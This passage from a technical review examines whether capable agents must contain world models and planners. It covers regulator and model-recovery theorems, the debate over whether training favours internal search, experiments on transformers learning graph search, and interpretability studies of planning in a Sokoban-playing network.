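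With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state changes which policy is best, and this symmetry makes each policy optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are so rare that they do not affect the result. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/*mⁿ* of the original set, which amounts to *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

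For 25 states and four actions, this comes to 50 bits. Writing down the policy also takes 50 bits, so every bit of the policy carries information about the world. But an environment of that size has 2,400 independent transition probabilities, and 50 bits constrain them very little.

The result is closer to Ruthenis's claim than most, because the system has only one goal. But it depends on the observer having no prior idea of what each action does. An observer who already knows that heaters warm rooms learns nothing new from the rule "heat when cold". Harwood and colleagues also state that their result does not establish what form a model takes inside the system.

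### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good at enough different goals reveals a nearly complete model of its world through its choices. They assume that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an accurate estimate of all these *transition probabilities*.

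The agent takes a goal and the history so far as input and returns its next action. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent must also satisfy a *regret bound*, which means that for every goal up to some depth, its probability of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best any policy could achieve. For example, if *δ* is 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

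Suppose a pump starts on 65% of attempts, and an outsider wants to learn this figure from the agent. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. If the agent first presses a red button, the pump must start at most *k* times in the next ten attempts. If it first presses a blue button, the pump must start more than *k* times. The agent can always make ten attempts, because there is no time limit, but it cannot influence how many of them work, so it can only choose the likelier branch.

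| *k* | Chance of at most *k* starts (red) | Chance of more than *k* starts (blue) | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Blue |
| 6 | 49% | 51% | Blue |
| 7 | 74% | 26% | Red |
| 8 | 91% | 9% | Red |

As *k* rises, a perfect agent switches from blue to red at 7, so the outsider estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with a *δ* of 0.1 might switch at 6 instead, where the branches are almost equally likely, and the estimate would be 6/10. The outsider only has to see the agent's first move for each goal. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the entire model.

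If *p* is the true probability and *N* the number of attempts in each goal, the error is at most

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − *δ*)) ).

A goal with *N* attempts has a depth of 2*N* + 1, so agents that can handle deeper goals must reveal more accurate models. For the pump and a perfect agent, the error limit is 0.15 with ten attempts and 0.015 with a thousand. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the figure to within 0.05 with a thousand attempts.

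The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the permitted error at *N* = 1,000 is as large as the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet a demanding standard without knowing about the rare events that a clever attacker would exploit.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, we can't use its behavior to put limits on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only has to know which action makes the desired result most likely. In a world where all actions have the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from its choices. This fits the earlier observation that prediction matters most when actions take a long time to work.

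The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret bound, but the procedure still worked fairly well. With 10,000 steps, its average error fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and deeper goals did not reduce it further. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because the agents themselves had a poor model of their world.

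The researchers built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the procedure can extract a model without access to the agent's internals, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

The theorem's premises also differ from those of Ruthenis's claim in two important ways. First, the theorem assumes an agent that accepts any goal from a large class, which is close to the goal-agnostic behaviour the claim is supposed to explain. The besieged thermostat has a single goal. It might face many subgoals, but they are unlikely to include counting pump starts to choose between a red and a blue button.

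The other difference is that the transition probabilities never change, which rules out novel attacks. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt, in which an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, and show that adapting to changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler always change together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if an attacker jams the pressure valve.

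Richens and colleagues mention a condition that resembles Ruthenis's emphasis on fatal failure. An agent that must succeed at such tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it, would have to meet the regret bound without practice, and so would need a model.

### Hidden states and bets

Real systems rarely see everything that matters, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Because the agent's first move may be random, the outsider looks at which button it is more likely to press. This requires a *δ* below one half, because an agent that chose between the branches by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

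Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two sequences joined by "or", are enough if the agent acts deterministically in a fully visible world. The error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n* for goals of depth *n*.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states is odd. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy is then to choose a button and wander at random, because a random walk will eventually make all ten attempts at starting the pump. The agent never finds out whether it succeeded. It needs to know the pump's reliability only because the goal refers to the pump's hidden state. If goals could refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a completely unobservable world could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem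 false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* handles hidden states more naturally, by having the agent bet on its own future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given result will follow a given sequence of actions. The analysis requires the agent to perform well only on average, and it allows random choices.

If a result has an 80% chance and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins 74% of its bets instead of the 80% it could have won. Its regret, the fraction of the best success rate that it loses, is 7.5%. In general, when the correct bet wins with probability ½ + *γ*, the regret is the share of wrong bets multiplied by 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*). An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most tests where the odds are far from even.

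The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a room is cold now, either because a window was open or because someone cut the gas main. If the heater runs for an hour, the room has a 90% chance of being warm in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must place the same bet in both. Whichever bet it chooses, it wins 90% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, when it could have won 90% in both, so its average regret is at least 44%. To do better, its memory must distinguish the two histories.

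Even perfect bets of this kind do not reveal the full model, because an agent bets the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. An observer can recover the probabilities if the agent must also choose between betting on the result and entering lotteries with different known odds. The changing fuel price in Wentworth's repair has the same effect. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

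These theorems make more realistic assumptions about observation and average performance, but their tests involve less planning. The test prescribes the actions, so the agent only has to predict what will follow, not find an action that leads to a goal. Good performance on such tests requires predictive information. A competent planner would need that information, but a system that predicts well and plans badly might need it too.

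### Recovering, storing and searching a model

A system can contain the information for a world model without storing the model as a separate part. The full table of moves for the 5 by 5 maze is an example, provided that every cell connects to every other. An observer can check for a wall between two neighbouring cells by looking up the best move from one to the other. If the move goes straight across, there is no wall. Forty such lookups, one for each border, recover the entire map. But the table holds only moves, so it has no single place to record a new wall.

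A system can also store a model separately and never search it. For example, a heating controller might simulate how cold the house will be at midnight and switch on whenever the answer is below 15 degrees. It uses the prediction of a distinct world model, but it does not compare plans or accept new goals. Evidence of a stored model is therefore not evidence of a planner either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows a model exists in the agent's policy but not that the agent uses it for planning.

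The table compares the theorems on whether they allow for hidden facts and whether they show something about the system's internal structure, two of Wentworth's requirements for a proof.

| Result | Can part of the world be hidden? | What the system must have |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | No | A fixed response to each state |
| Internal model principle | Yes | A part that can generate the disturbance's pattern |
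| Touchette–Lloyd theorem | Yes | Information about the current state |
| Harwood and colleagues | No | A limited amount of information about the environment |
| Richens and colleagues | No | Choices from which the transition probabilities are recoverable |
| Cifuentes | Yes, but the goals refer to it | The same |
| *What Capable Agents Must Know* | Yes | Memory that separates histories with opposite predictions |

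Of these results, only the internal model principle identifies a working part inside the system, and none proves that the system contains a search process. *What Capable Agents Must Know* derives "informational modularity", which means that if the tests fall into separate groups, the memory must preserve the distinctions each group needs. But a single memory with no separate parts could preserve them all, so this is not the separation into modules that Wentworth wants.

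The size of the world causes a different problem. The theorem by Richens and colleagues holds for any finite number of states, but the model it recovers has a separate probability for each combination of state, action and next state. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰⁰ pairs of states for every action. An embedded system can hold accurate information about so many transitions only if they follow some compact pattern. If they do not, the system cannot hold the model, and the theorem implies that it cannot be competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that general competence over long periods is possible only in domains whose workings an agent can feasibly learn.

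The gaps in these proofs do not disprove the conjecture. The maze table is a system with no planner, but it works only because the maze is small. Wentworth's model for a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved it for one formal system of arithmetic, but his argument carries over to any other that is expressive enough. A disproof would also have to hold in environments with realistic structure, such as a limit on how fast influences can travel and physical laws that are the same everywhere.

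The regret bound may help prove a theorem about search, because its proof uses only a tiny fraction of the goals the bound covers. As Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. If each of the next ten steps can leave a light on or off, there are 1,024 possible sequences. Any set of these sequences can be a goal, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ goals, a number with more than 300 digits. An agent that did well on all of them could not store a separate answer for each, so it would have to compute them from something much smaller. To show that this computation was a search, a proof would have to rule out compact heuristics as well as lookup tables.

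## Can training or evolution find a general planner?

The fourth step of the argument is that evolution or training can find a general planner. Both work mostly by small changes, and a partial planner may be worse than none, so this step requires a path from simple reflexes to planning where each stage is useful by itself.

### From reflexes to planning

Ruthenis sketches such a route in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, using the platform-game player described earlier, and intends it to apply to evolution too. The player starts with fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile comes near or moving right when the objective is on the right.

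Next, the player learns to adjust these reactions by a fixed formula when something simple varies, such as the height of its jump. It has to remember the measured height during the level, which takes a little memory, but it doesn't need to represent a goal. Ruthenis thinks GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already adjust itself in this way.

When abilities combine in too many ways for stored adjustments to cover, the player has to use trial and error. To tell which experiments work, it has to represent some goal, which its reflexes never required. Ruthenis suggests looking for a network that experiments with an unfamiliar object after its weights have stopped changing. Even this behaviour would be hard to interpret, because nobody can say exactly how many combinations are too many to memorise.

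Because experiments can do damage, the player then moves its practice into an internal model. It already knows when to jump and when to shoot, but it also needs to represent how spikes and vases respond to jumping and shooting. At this stage its model describes a typical level rather than the one it is in. It practises in the model until its reflexes suit its new combination of abilities, then plays the real level by reflex.

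A typical level is a poor guide if objects also combine in endless ways, so the player gains by updating its model to match what it sees. It needs concepts for the combinations, such as an enemy covered in poisoned spikes, and saves memory by keeping only the properties that matter for play. Once the model describes the current level, the player can start to plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before taking any.

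Ruthenis expects the reflexes to overrule the planner at first. But a planner can steer the system into unfamiliar situations, where reflexes fail and planning is more useful, so training or evolution gives the planner more and more influence. The steering argument assumes that the system has some choice about the situations it meets, which a network that learns from a fixed collection of examples does not have.

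Ruthenis admits that nobody has observed this process, and says that existing systems have fully reached only one stage, adjusting known rules. A network that plays the platform game CoinRun supposedly has part of a simple world model, but everything else from trial and error onwards is conjecture. Ruthenis is more confident of some general ideas behind the story, including that a system must optimise internally to perform efficiently across very different environments, and that planning gradually takes over the network in which it appears.

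The story answers the worry that half a planner would be useless, since each stage improves the player's score before the next one exists. It also shows that the later stages help only if the environment varies enough. If only jump height varied, the fixed formula would be enough.

### Does training favour compact solutions?

Wentworth gives a reason to expect a planner regardless of the route by which it arises. The fewer of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) a policy needs, the more of them can take any value without changing the policy. More of the possible settings therefore produce a compact policy, so training is more likely to find it. Suppose a network has 100 parameters with 16 possible values each. If a planner fixes 40 of them, 16⁶⁰ settings produce it. If a bundle of heuristics fixes 50, only 16⁵⁰ settings produce it, about 1.1 trillion times fewer.

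Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, had just criticized an earlier version of this argument. Gradient descent is the standard way of training a network. Vendrov's first objection was that a short program may take far too long to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a pack of cards until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so using some of it on search leaves less for better heuristics.

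Vendrov allowed for exceptions such as randomly generated mazes, which may have no shortcuts to learn. Search then takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could favor it. He also used "search" more narrowly than Wentworth, for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best. He remarked in the comments that human problem solvers hardly search by that standard, because they evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. His objection about running time therefore applies much more strongly to exhaustive methods than to a planner that breaks a problem up and considers a few good options.

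Vendrov partly changed his mind in response to Wentworth's post. He wrote in the comments that general ways of producing heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong argument for expecting something like A* to emerge, despite the computation it needs. He still rejected the argument from compactness. In his view, networks generalise because training favours a low *L2 norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which is different from a short description. For example, a thousand random weights between −0.01 and 0.01 have a norm of about 0.18 but no short description, while a thousand weights all equal to 1 have a norm of about 32 and can be described in one line.

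The argument from volume also has a gap. Vendrov pointed out, in an exchange with Vladimir Nesov under his own post, that if a policy is just a square matrix of parameters, almost every random setting gives a matrix that can't be described more briefly than by writing it out. Each simple policy may fill more space than each complicated one, but there are far more complicated ones. Suppose that, in the example with 100 parameters, ten trillion different bundles of heuristics score as well as the planner. A successful setting picked at random would then produce a bundle about nine times in ten. Nesov's version avoids this by describing behaviour only roughly, so that many settings count as the same policy, but how much that helps depends on how rough the description is.

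Vendrov also argued that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred. In 2022 he put the practical limit at about a factor of two, beyond which performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in which the parameters can move make no difference, that is already an enormous volume. Free directions also do not always correspond to parameters that an engineer can delete. If a network works whenever the product of two weights is 6, doubling one and halving the other has no effect, but setting either to zero breaks the network.

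Bushnaq's more ambitious reply was that a low norm and a simple solution could be nearly the same thing. Training ends in a basin, a region of settings with low error. According to his calculations for networks with more parameters than they need, the basin is wider when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. A penalty on large weights should reduce the exchange of information between parts of a network, which should leave it with fewer features. Vendrov said that this would be a crux for him. However, Bushnaq gave only a summary and had not yet formalised the step about exchanging information.

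### Memorising or solving

Experiments with small networks provide better evidence on whether training prefers simple solutions. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on problems that each have a hidden list of eight numbers. In every example, the network sees eight inputs and a result, which is calculated by multiplying each input by the matching hidden number, adding up the products, and adding some noise. After up to 16 examples, the network has to predict the result for the next set of inputs.

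The training problems used a limited collection of lists of hidden numbers, so the network could succeed in two ways. It could memorise the collection and favour the lists that best fit the examples, which is the best possible method for the training problems. Or it could calculate the hidden numbers from the examples using ridge regression, a standard formula that also works for lists outside the collection.

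Networks that trained on few lists memorised them and did badly on new ones. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, more training on the same lists brought the network closer to the memorising method. Above that threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would still have scored better on the training problems. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold, and extra layers or larger internal representations raised it. Limited capacity therefore favoured the general method here, as the third step of the argument requires.

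Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why training can produce the method with the worse training score. They studied the same regression problem and two new ones. In one of the new problems, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can do this either by identifying which of the training urns the balls came from or by counting the colours so far.

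Their account weighs how well a method fits against how complicated it is. The balance in favour of memorising is

*γN*^(1 − *α*) × Δ*L* − *C*,

where *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising method's error is on the training problems, and *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants *α* and *γ* depend on the setting. Early in training, *N* is small and the penalty dominates, so the network uses the general method. As evidence accumulates, the better fit wins and the network starts to memorise. The changeover comes when the balance is zero, at

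*N* = (*C* / (*γ*Δ*L*))^(1/(1 − *α*)).

More varied problems delay the changeover because they give the memorising method more to store and shrink its advantage in fit. If *α* is 0.5, for instance, doubling *C* and halving Δ*L* makes the changeover come 16 times later. This agrees with the earlier formula by Hubinger and colleagues, in which an internal optimiser is worth more when the environment has more versions.

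With three constants fitted for each setting, the account closely predicted the networks' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity from the compressed size of the code and data it needs. This is a practical stand-in for description length, which Vendrov doubted mattered in training, so the account's success gives Wentworth some support. But Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a simple relation between a method's description length and how hard it is for a network to implement, which they consider a crucial limitation. They also found that the penalty for complexity falls as networks get wider, so larger networks memorise more.

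The two groups disagree about what happens when training is very diverse. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold only ever move closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even such networks slowly drift back towards memorising, although the changeover might never finish if the two methods give almost the same answers.

A system that keeps meeting new problems has no fixed set to memorise, which is close to the pressure towards generality that Ruthenis described. However, these networks learned to count colours or apply a formula. That formula, ridge regression, is closely related to the least-squares formula for setting heaters, and it does not compare plans. Training can clearly produce a general method rather than a memorised one, but a planner has to carry out a series of steps, and a network may not be able to perform enough of them.

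### How far a network can look in one pass

A *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each output. In every layer, each position in the input can collect information from other positions and calculate with it. If each layer could extend the search by only one step along a route, a network with ten layers could search at most ten steps ahead.

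A network can do better by doubling the distance it covers with each layer. Suppose it reads a list of places and the direct connections between them. One layer can give each place a record of every place one step away. The next layer adds the records of those neighboring places, so each record covers two steps. The following layers extend this to four steps and then eight.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps in this way. The network uses the records to improve on *depth-first search*, a method that keeps moving to unvisited neighbours and backs up at dead ends. Before each move, it checks which unvisited neighbours lead to the goal by a route that fits within its look-ahead. It moves to the first such neighbour, or continues the ordinary search if there is none.

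This rule gives an odd result in the maze used earlier to run A*. The walker starts at S with Y as its goal and checks its neighbours in the order up, right, down, left.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead | Moves taken to reach Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 |

With three or four layers, Y is out of range, so the walker tries the first open direction, up, and goes the long way round. With five layers, the search finds that only the downward move leads to Y within five steps. With six layers, the upward move also passes the test, because Y is six steps away if the walker goes up and straight back. The walker tries up first, so it takes that move and then follows the search round the whole ring. As Ma and Sojoudi note, this kind of yes-or-no test does not select the shortest route. A rule that always chose the neighbour nearest the goal would avoid the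 mistake.

According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), theoretical work suggests that even with doubling, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the size of the map. This growth is slow enough that a network with a few dozen layers could in principle look billions of steps ahead.

Width is the more serious limit. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, each internal list has an entry for every place on the map. That is fine for a maze with 18 open cells. For the row of 30 switches that counts upwards in binary, 33 layers would give enough look-ahead, but each list would need more than a billion entries, one for each combination of switches. Doubling therefore helps only when someone can list every place on the map.

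A *recurrent* network can compute for longer because it feeds its results back through the same layers. Running eight layers a hundred times gives 800 rounds of calculation with no extra weights. Recurrence also makes it easier to reuse a planner on subproblems. Without it, a planner in layers 10 to 20 cannot help with a subproblem that first appears in layer 30, so training would have to build a second copy in later layers. The copies use up the memory that a shared planner would have saved. Vendrov therefore thought that the recursive structure of search favours a general planner only in recurrent networks.

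Transformers can get much the same benefit by writing. A language model produces text a piece at a time, using what it has already written as input. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer that writes down every move can carry out a full depth-first search with only two layers. The first layer records which place each connection comes from. In the second, one component gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour, and another gives a lower score to the place the search came from. The network picks the highest score, so it backs up only when there are no unvisited neighbours. The limit on look-ahead therefore applies to a single pass, and much less to a model that can reason at length in writing before it answers.

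### Learning to search a map

Those proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of millions of small maps with one-way connections and no loops. A six-layer transformer received each map as a list of connections, with a start and a goal, and had to output the next place on a route between them.

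The choice of training maps strongly affected the network's performance. On random maps, looking one or two steps ahead is nearly always enough to rule out the wrong branches. A network trained on such maps did badly when it had to look further, even at distances that occasionally appeared in its training data, such as five steps. The researchers then built a training set with no useful shortcuts, in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on new maps of both kinds.

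To find out how the network worked, Saparov and colleagues disturbed individual connections between positions and traced which ones affected the answer. They found the doubling method in nearly all the cases they examined, and not in an untrained network, so training had discovered a real search algorithm. But the algorithm stopped improving once it was good enough for the training problems. A network trained on distances up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer, and it often merged smaller records than it could have because its training never required the largest ones.

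As the maps grew, the chance of successfully training an eight-layer network became vanishingly small. On maps with 31 places, bigger networks did not reliably need less training to find the solution. When the network could write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough to learn every map size the researchers tried. But training still got harder as the maps grew, and the extra computation that larger networks need cancelled any benefit from their size.

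The researchers concluded that standard training will probably not give future transformers robust search. This extrapolates a long way from very small networks trained only on this task, and they acknowledge that much larger models or a better training curriculum might help. The result is still a problem for the fourth step, because the networks did not learn robust search even with unlimited examples, no shortcuts and an architecture that can express the solution.

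Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find depth-first search with more help. They trained a two-layer network on a single map shape, with the place names shuffled in every possible way. The network learned to search every map with the same number of places, including maps with loops. In an experiment with 16 places, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations drawn from 300 random maps.

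However, they had built the first layer by hand, fixed part of the second, and started the remaining weights from carefully chosen values, so training only had to learn how strongly the components should respond. The contrast with Saparov and colleagues suggests that tuning a search may be easy once most of its parts are in place, and that the hard part is assembling several parts that are useless alone. Ruthenis's route is meant to solve this problem, but neither experiment tests it, because the networks had no reflexes to build on and no reason to develop a world model before a planner.

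### Evolution and human planning

Both of Vendrov's reservations are weaker for animals. Brains are recurrent, so they can reuse the same circuits for as long as a problem requires. Evolution also works under what Vendrov calls a genomic bottleneck. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. Evolution therefore favors compactness far more strongly than gradient descent does, since gradient descent adjusts every weight separately. Still, a compact genome could encode good learning rules without encoding a planner.

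Humans are the usual proof that a selection process can produce a general planner, and people do look ahead in games. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted people's moves with a model that searches a tree of possible continuations, most promising first, and scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row. The model searched deeper when fitted to stronger players, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones. It also predicted how long people took and where they looked, which makes it more likely that they were exploring moves. But experts also remembered positions more accurately, so their advantage did not come from depth alone.

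Planning a few moves ahead on a small board is different from planning a career, and most human competence may come from something other than planning. In the comments under his post, Vendrov argued that humans succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale, not because individuals are particularly good at search.

In a stronger version of the objection, long-range planning is itself a set of habits that people pick up from one another. Someone who starts paying into a pension at 25 may do it because their parents did, or because it is what responsible people do, rather than to reach a goal forty years away. They can't have learned it by trial and error, since the result comes far too late, but they get approval at once, which can reinforce the habit. Over many generations, people copy the habits of those who do well, so their behaviour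 comes to look as if a planner had produced it. On this view, humans have gone through something like the early stages of Ruthenis's route, and culture has supplied the rest.

The best reply is that where a skill comes from does not determine how general it is. A student may learn from a teacher to work backwards from a goal, then use the method on a problem the teacher never saw, and that student has a general-purpose planner. People also improve at unfamiliar games with only the rules and nobody to copy, and they sometimes solve serious problems for which no habit exists. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, for example, engineers had to make square air filters fit a system built for round ones, using only materials the crew had on board.

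This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because games give quick feedback, and the Apollo engineers had years of training and could test their design on the ground. It shows that people can plan for new goals, but not how much of their everyday success depends on such planning, or whether evolution built the ability in. If people's planning ability came mostly from culture, the selection process that produced it acted on minds that could already copy, remember and generalise. A network that learns from human writing might then pick up the same methods by imitation, without going through Ruthenis's stages.

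## Looking for planning inside game-playing networks

A network that plays a game well may be planning, or it may be applying learned responses without looking ahead. Its moves can look the same either way, so researchers test how it uses extra computing time, read its internal activity, and edit that activity to see whether its play changes.

### Telling a plan from a reflex

One test for planning is whether a network plays better when given extra computation time. A planner can use that time to look further ahead, while a simple reflex gives the same answer however long it has. But a network that doesn't plan might improve too, if it needs a few rounds of computation just to process the board. The test can also miss a planner that does all its planning in one pass and cannot use more time.

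Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the network's moves ten turns ahead, the network may have planned them. However, moves can be predictable without a plan. If a walker takes the rightmost exit from every cell of a maze, anyone with the map can work out the route in advance, and a powerful probe could do the same. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with baseline probes that see only the board. Even then, the network may not use the information that the probe finds.

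An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the plan that the probe finds. Researchers change the network's internal activity so that the probe decodes a different plan, then check whether the network follows the new one. Even if it does, the change might only have dictated the next move. A large change can also disrupt the network so badly that it plays strangely for reasons unrelated to planning. The evidence is stronger if researchers edit a later step of the plan and the network changes its earlier moves to fit.

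### A network with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. The networks learned only from rewards: a point for each box on a target, ten for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move.

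The best network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no search procedure and received no model of the game, but its memory has the shape of the board. Each of its three layers stores a list of numbers for every square and updates each list using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next move. It also sends a summary of the whole board to every square.

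| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (many layers, no memory between moves) | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 84% |
| LSTM with no map-shaped memory | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of possible moves | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Spreads values across a map | 56% |

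All three designs with built-in planning did worse than the plain convolutional network. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and the DRC did well on their tests. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When they let it compute for up to ten steps before its first move, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while the same delay did not help the LSTM without a map.

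Memorising levels cannot explain these results, but good heuristics might. Explicit search also solved more of the hardest levels, though it took longer. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours, while a larger DRC on its own solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) looked inside a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels. The paper counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

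For every square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from where. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer's main memory held for that square. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases with few false alarms.

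In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A baseline given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When both were also given the eight surrounding squares, the baseline scored about 0.4 and the probe 0.93 or slightly higher. Neither baseline was given the whole board, so the comparison shows that the network's activations at each square contained information from farther away, but not how the network computed it.

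The network seems to store its plan as a map of arrows, not as a list of moves. Probes for the action in three steps' time, and for similar quantities, did only slightly better than a baseline. When the network was held still for five steps, the arrows became steadily more accurate. During training, the arrows appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra steps.

To test whether the arrows affected the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

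| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same edit with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely, which shows why this comparison is necessary. Interventions on the player's path were much less effective without the "never" patterns, so part of their success came from blocking the short route.

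### A box in the doorway

This small level shows why a Sokoban player has to think beyond the next move. W is the player, B is a box, T is a target and # is a wall. Everything outside the drawing is also wall.

```
      a   b   c   d   e   f   g
  1   #   #   #   #   #   .   .
  2   T   B   .   .   T   B   W
  3   #   #   #   #   #   .   .
  4   #   #   #   #   #   .   .
```

If the player moves left, the near box slides from f2 onto the target at e2 and earns a point. But the box then blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box, and the level is lost.

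Working backwards from the far box avoids this mistake. To push that box from b2 onto a2, the player has to stand at c2. The only way to c2 is through d2 and e2, so e2 must stay empty for now. So the player first goes round to f1 and pushes the near box down to f3, then walks along the corridor and pushes the far box onto a2. After coming back out, the player goes round to f4, pushes the near box up to f2, and then pushes it left onto e2. The solution takes 19 moves.

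Bush and colleagues tested their network on 80 levels of this type at each of several corridor lengths. The network needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps at ten squares, and three at fourteen. If the network only needed the extra steps to process the board, longer corridors would not obviously require more of them.

The arrows show what happened during the extra steps. In examples with the longest corridors, the player's path at first led straight into the near box, pushing it into the doorway. A chain of arrows then grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the chain reached the target in the doorway, the start of the plan changed and the network pushed the near box aside.

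The researchers could produce the same change without giving the network extra time. On another 200 levels of this kind, the network solved none if it had to start at once. They then edited the second layer to add one arrow, for the player stepping onto the target in the doorway, which is where the backward chain would have arrived. With this edit, the network solved many of the levels. The arrow described a later step by the player, but it changed what the network did with the box first. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the network uses its plan to choose its actions.

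### How the arrows spread

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. Many of the numbers the network stores for each square directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The network's filters, which calculate each square's new numbers from those of its neighbours, extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a path hits an obstacle, the network prunes it, and another can replace it.

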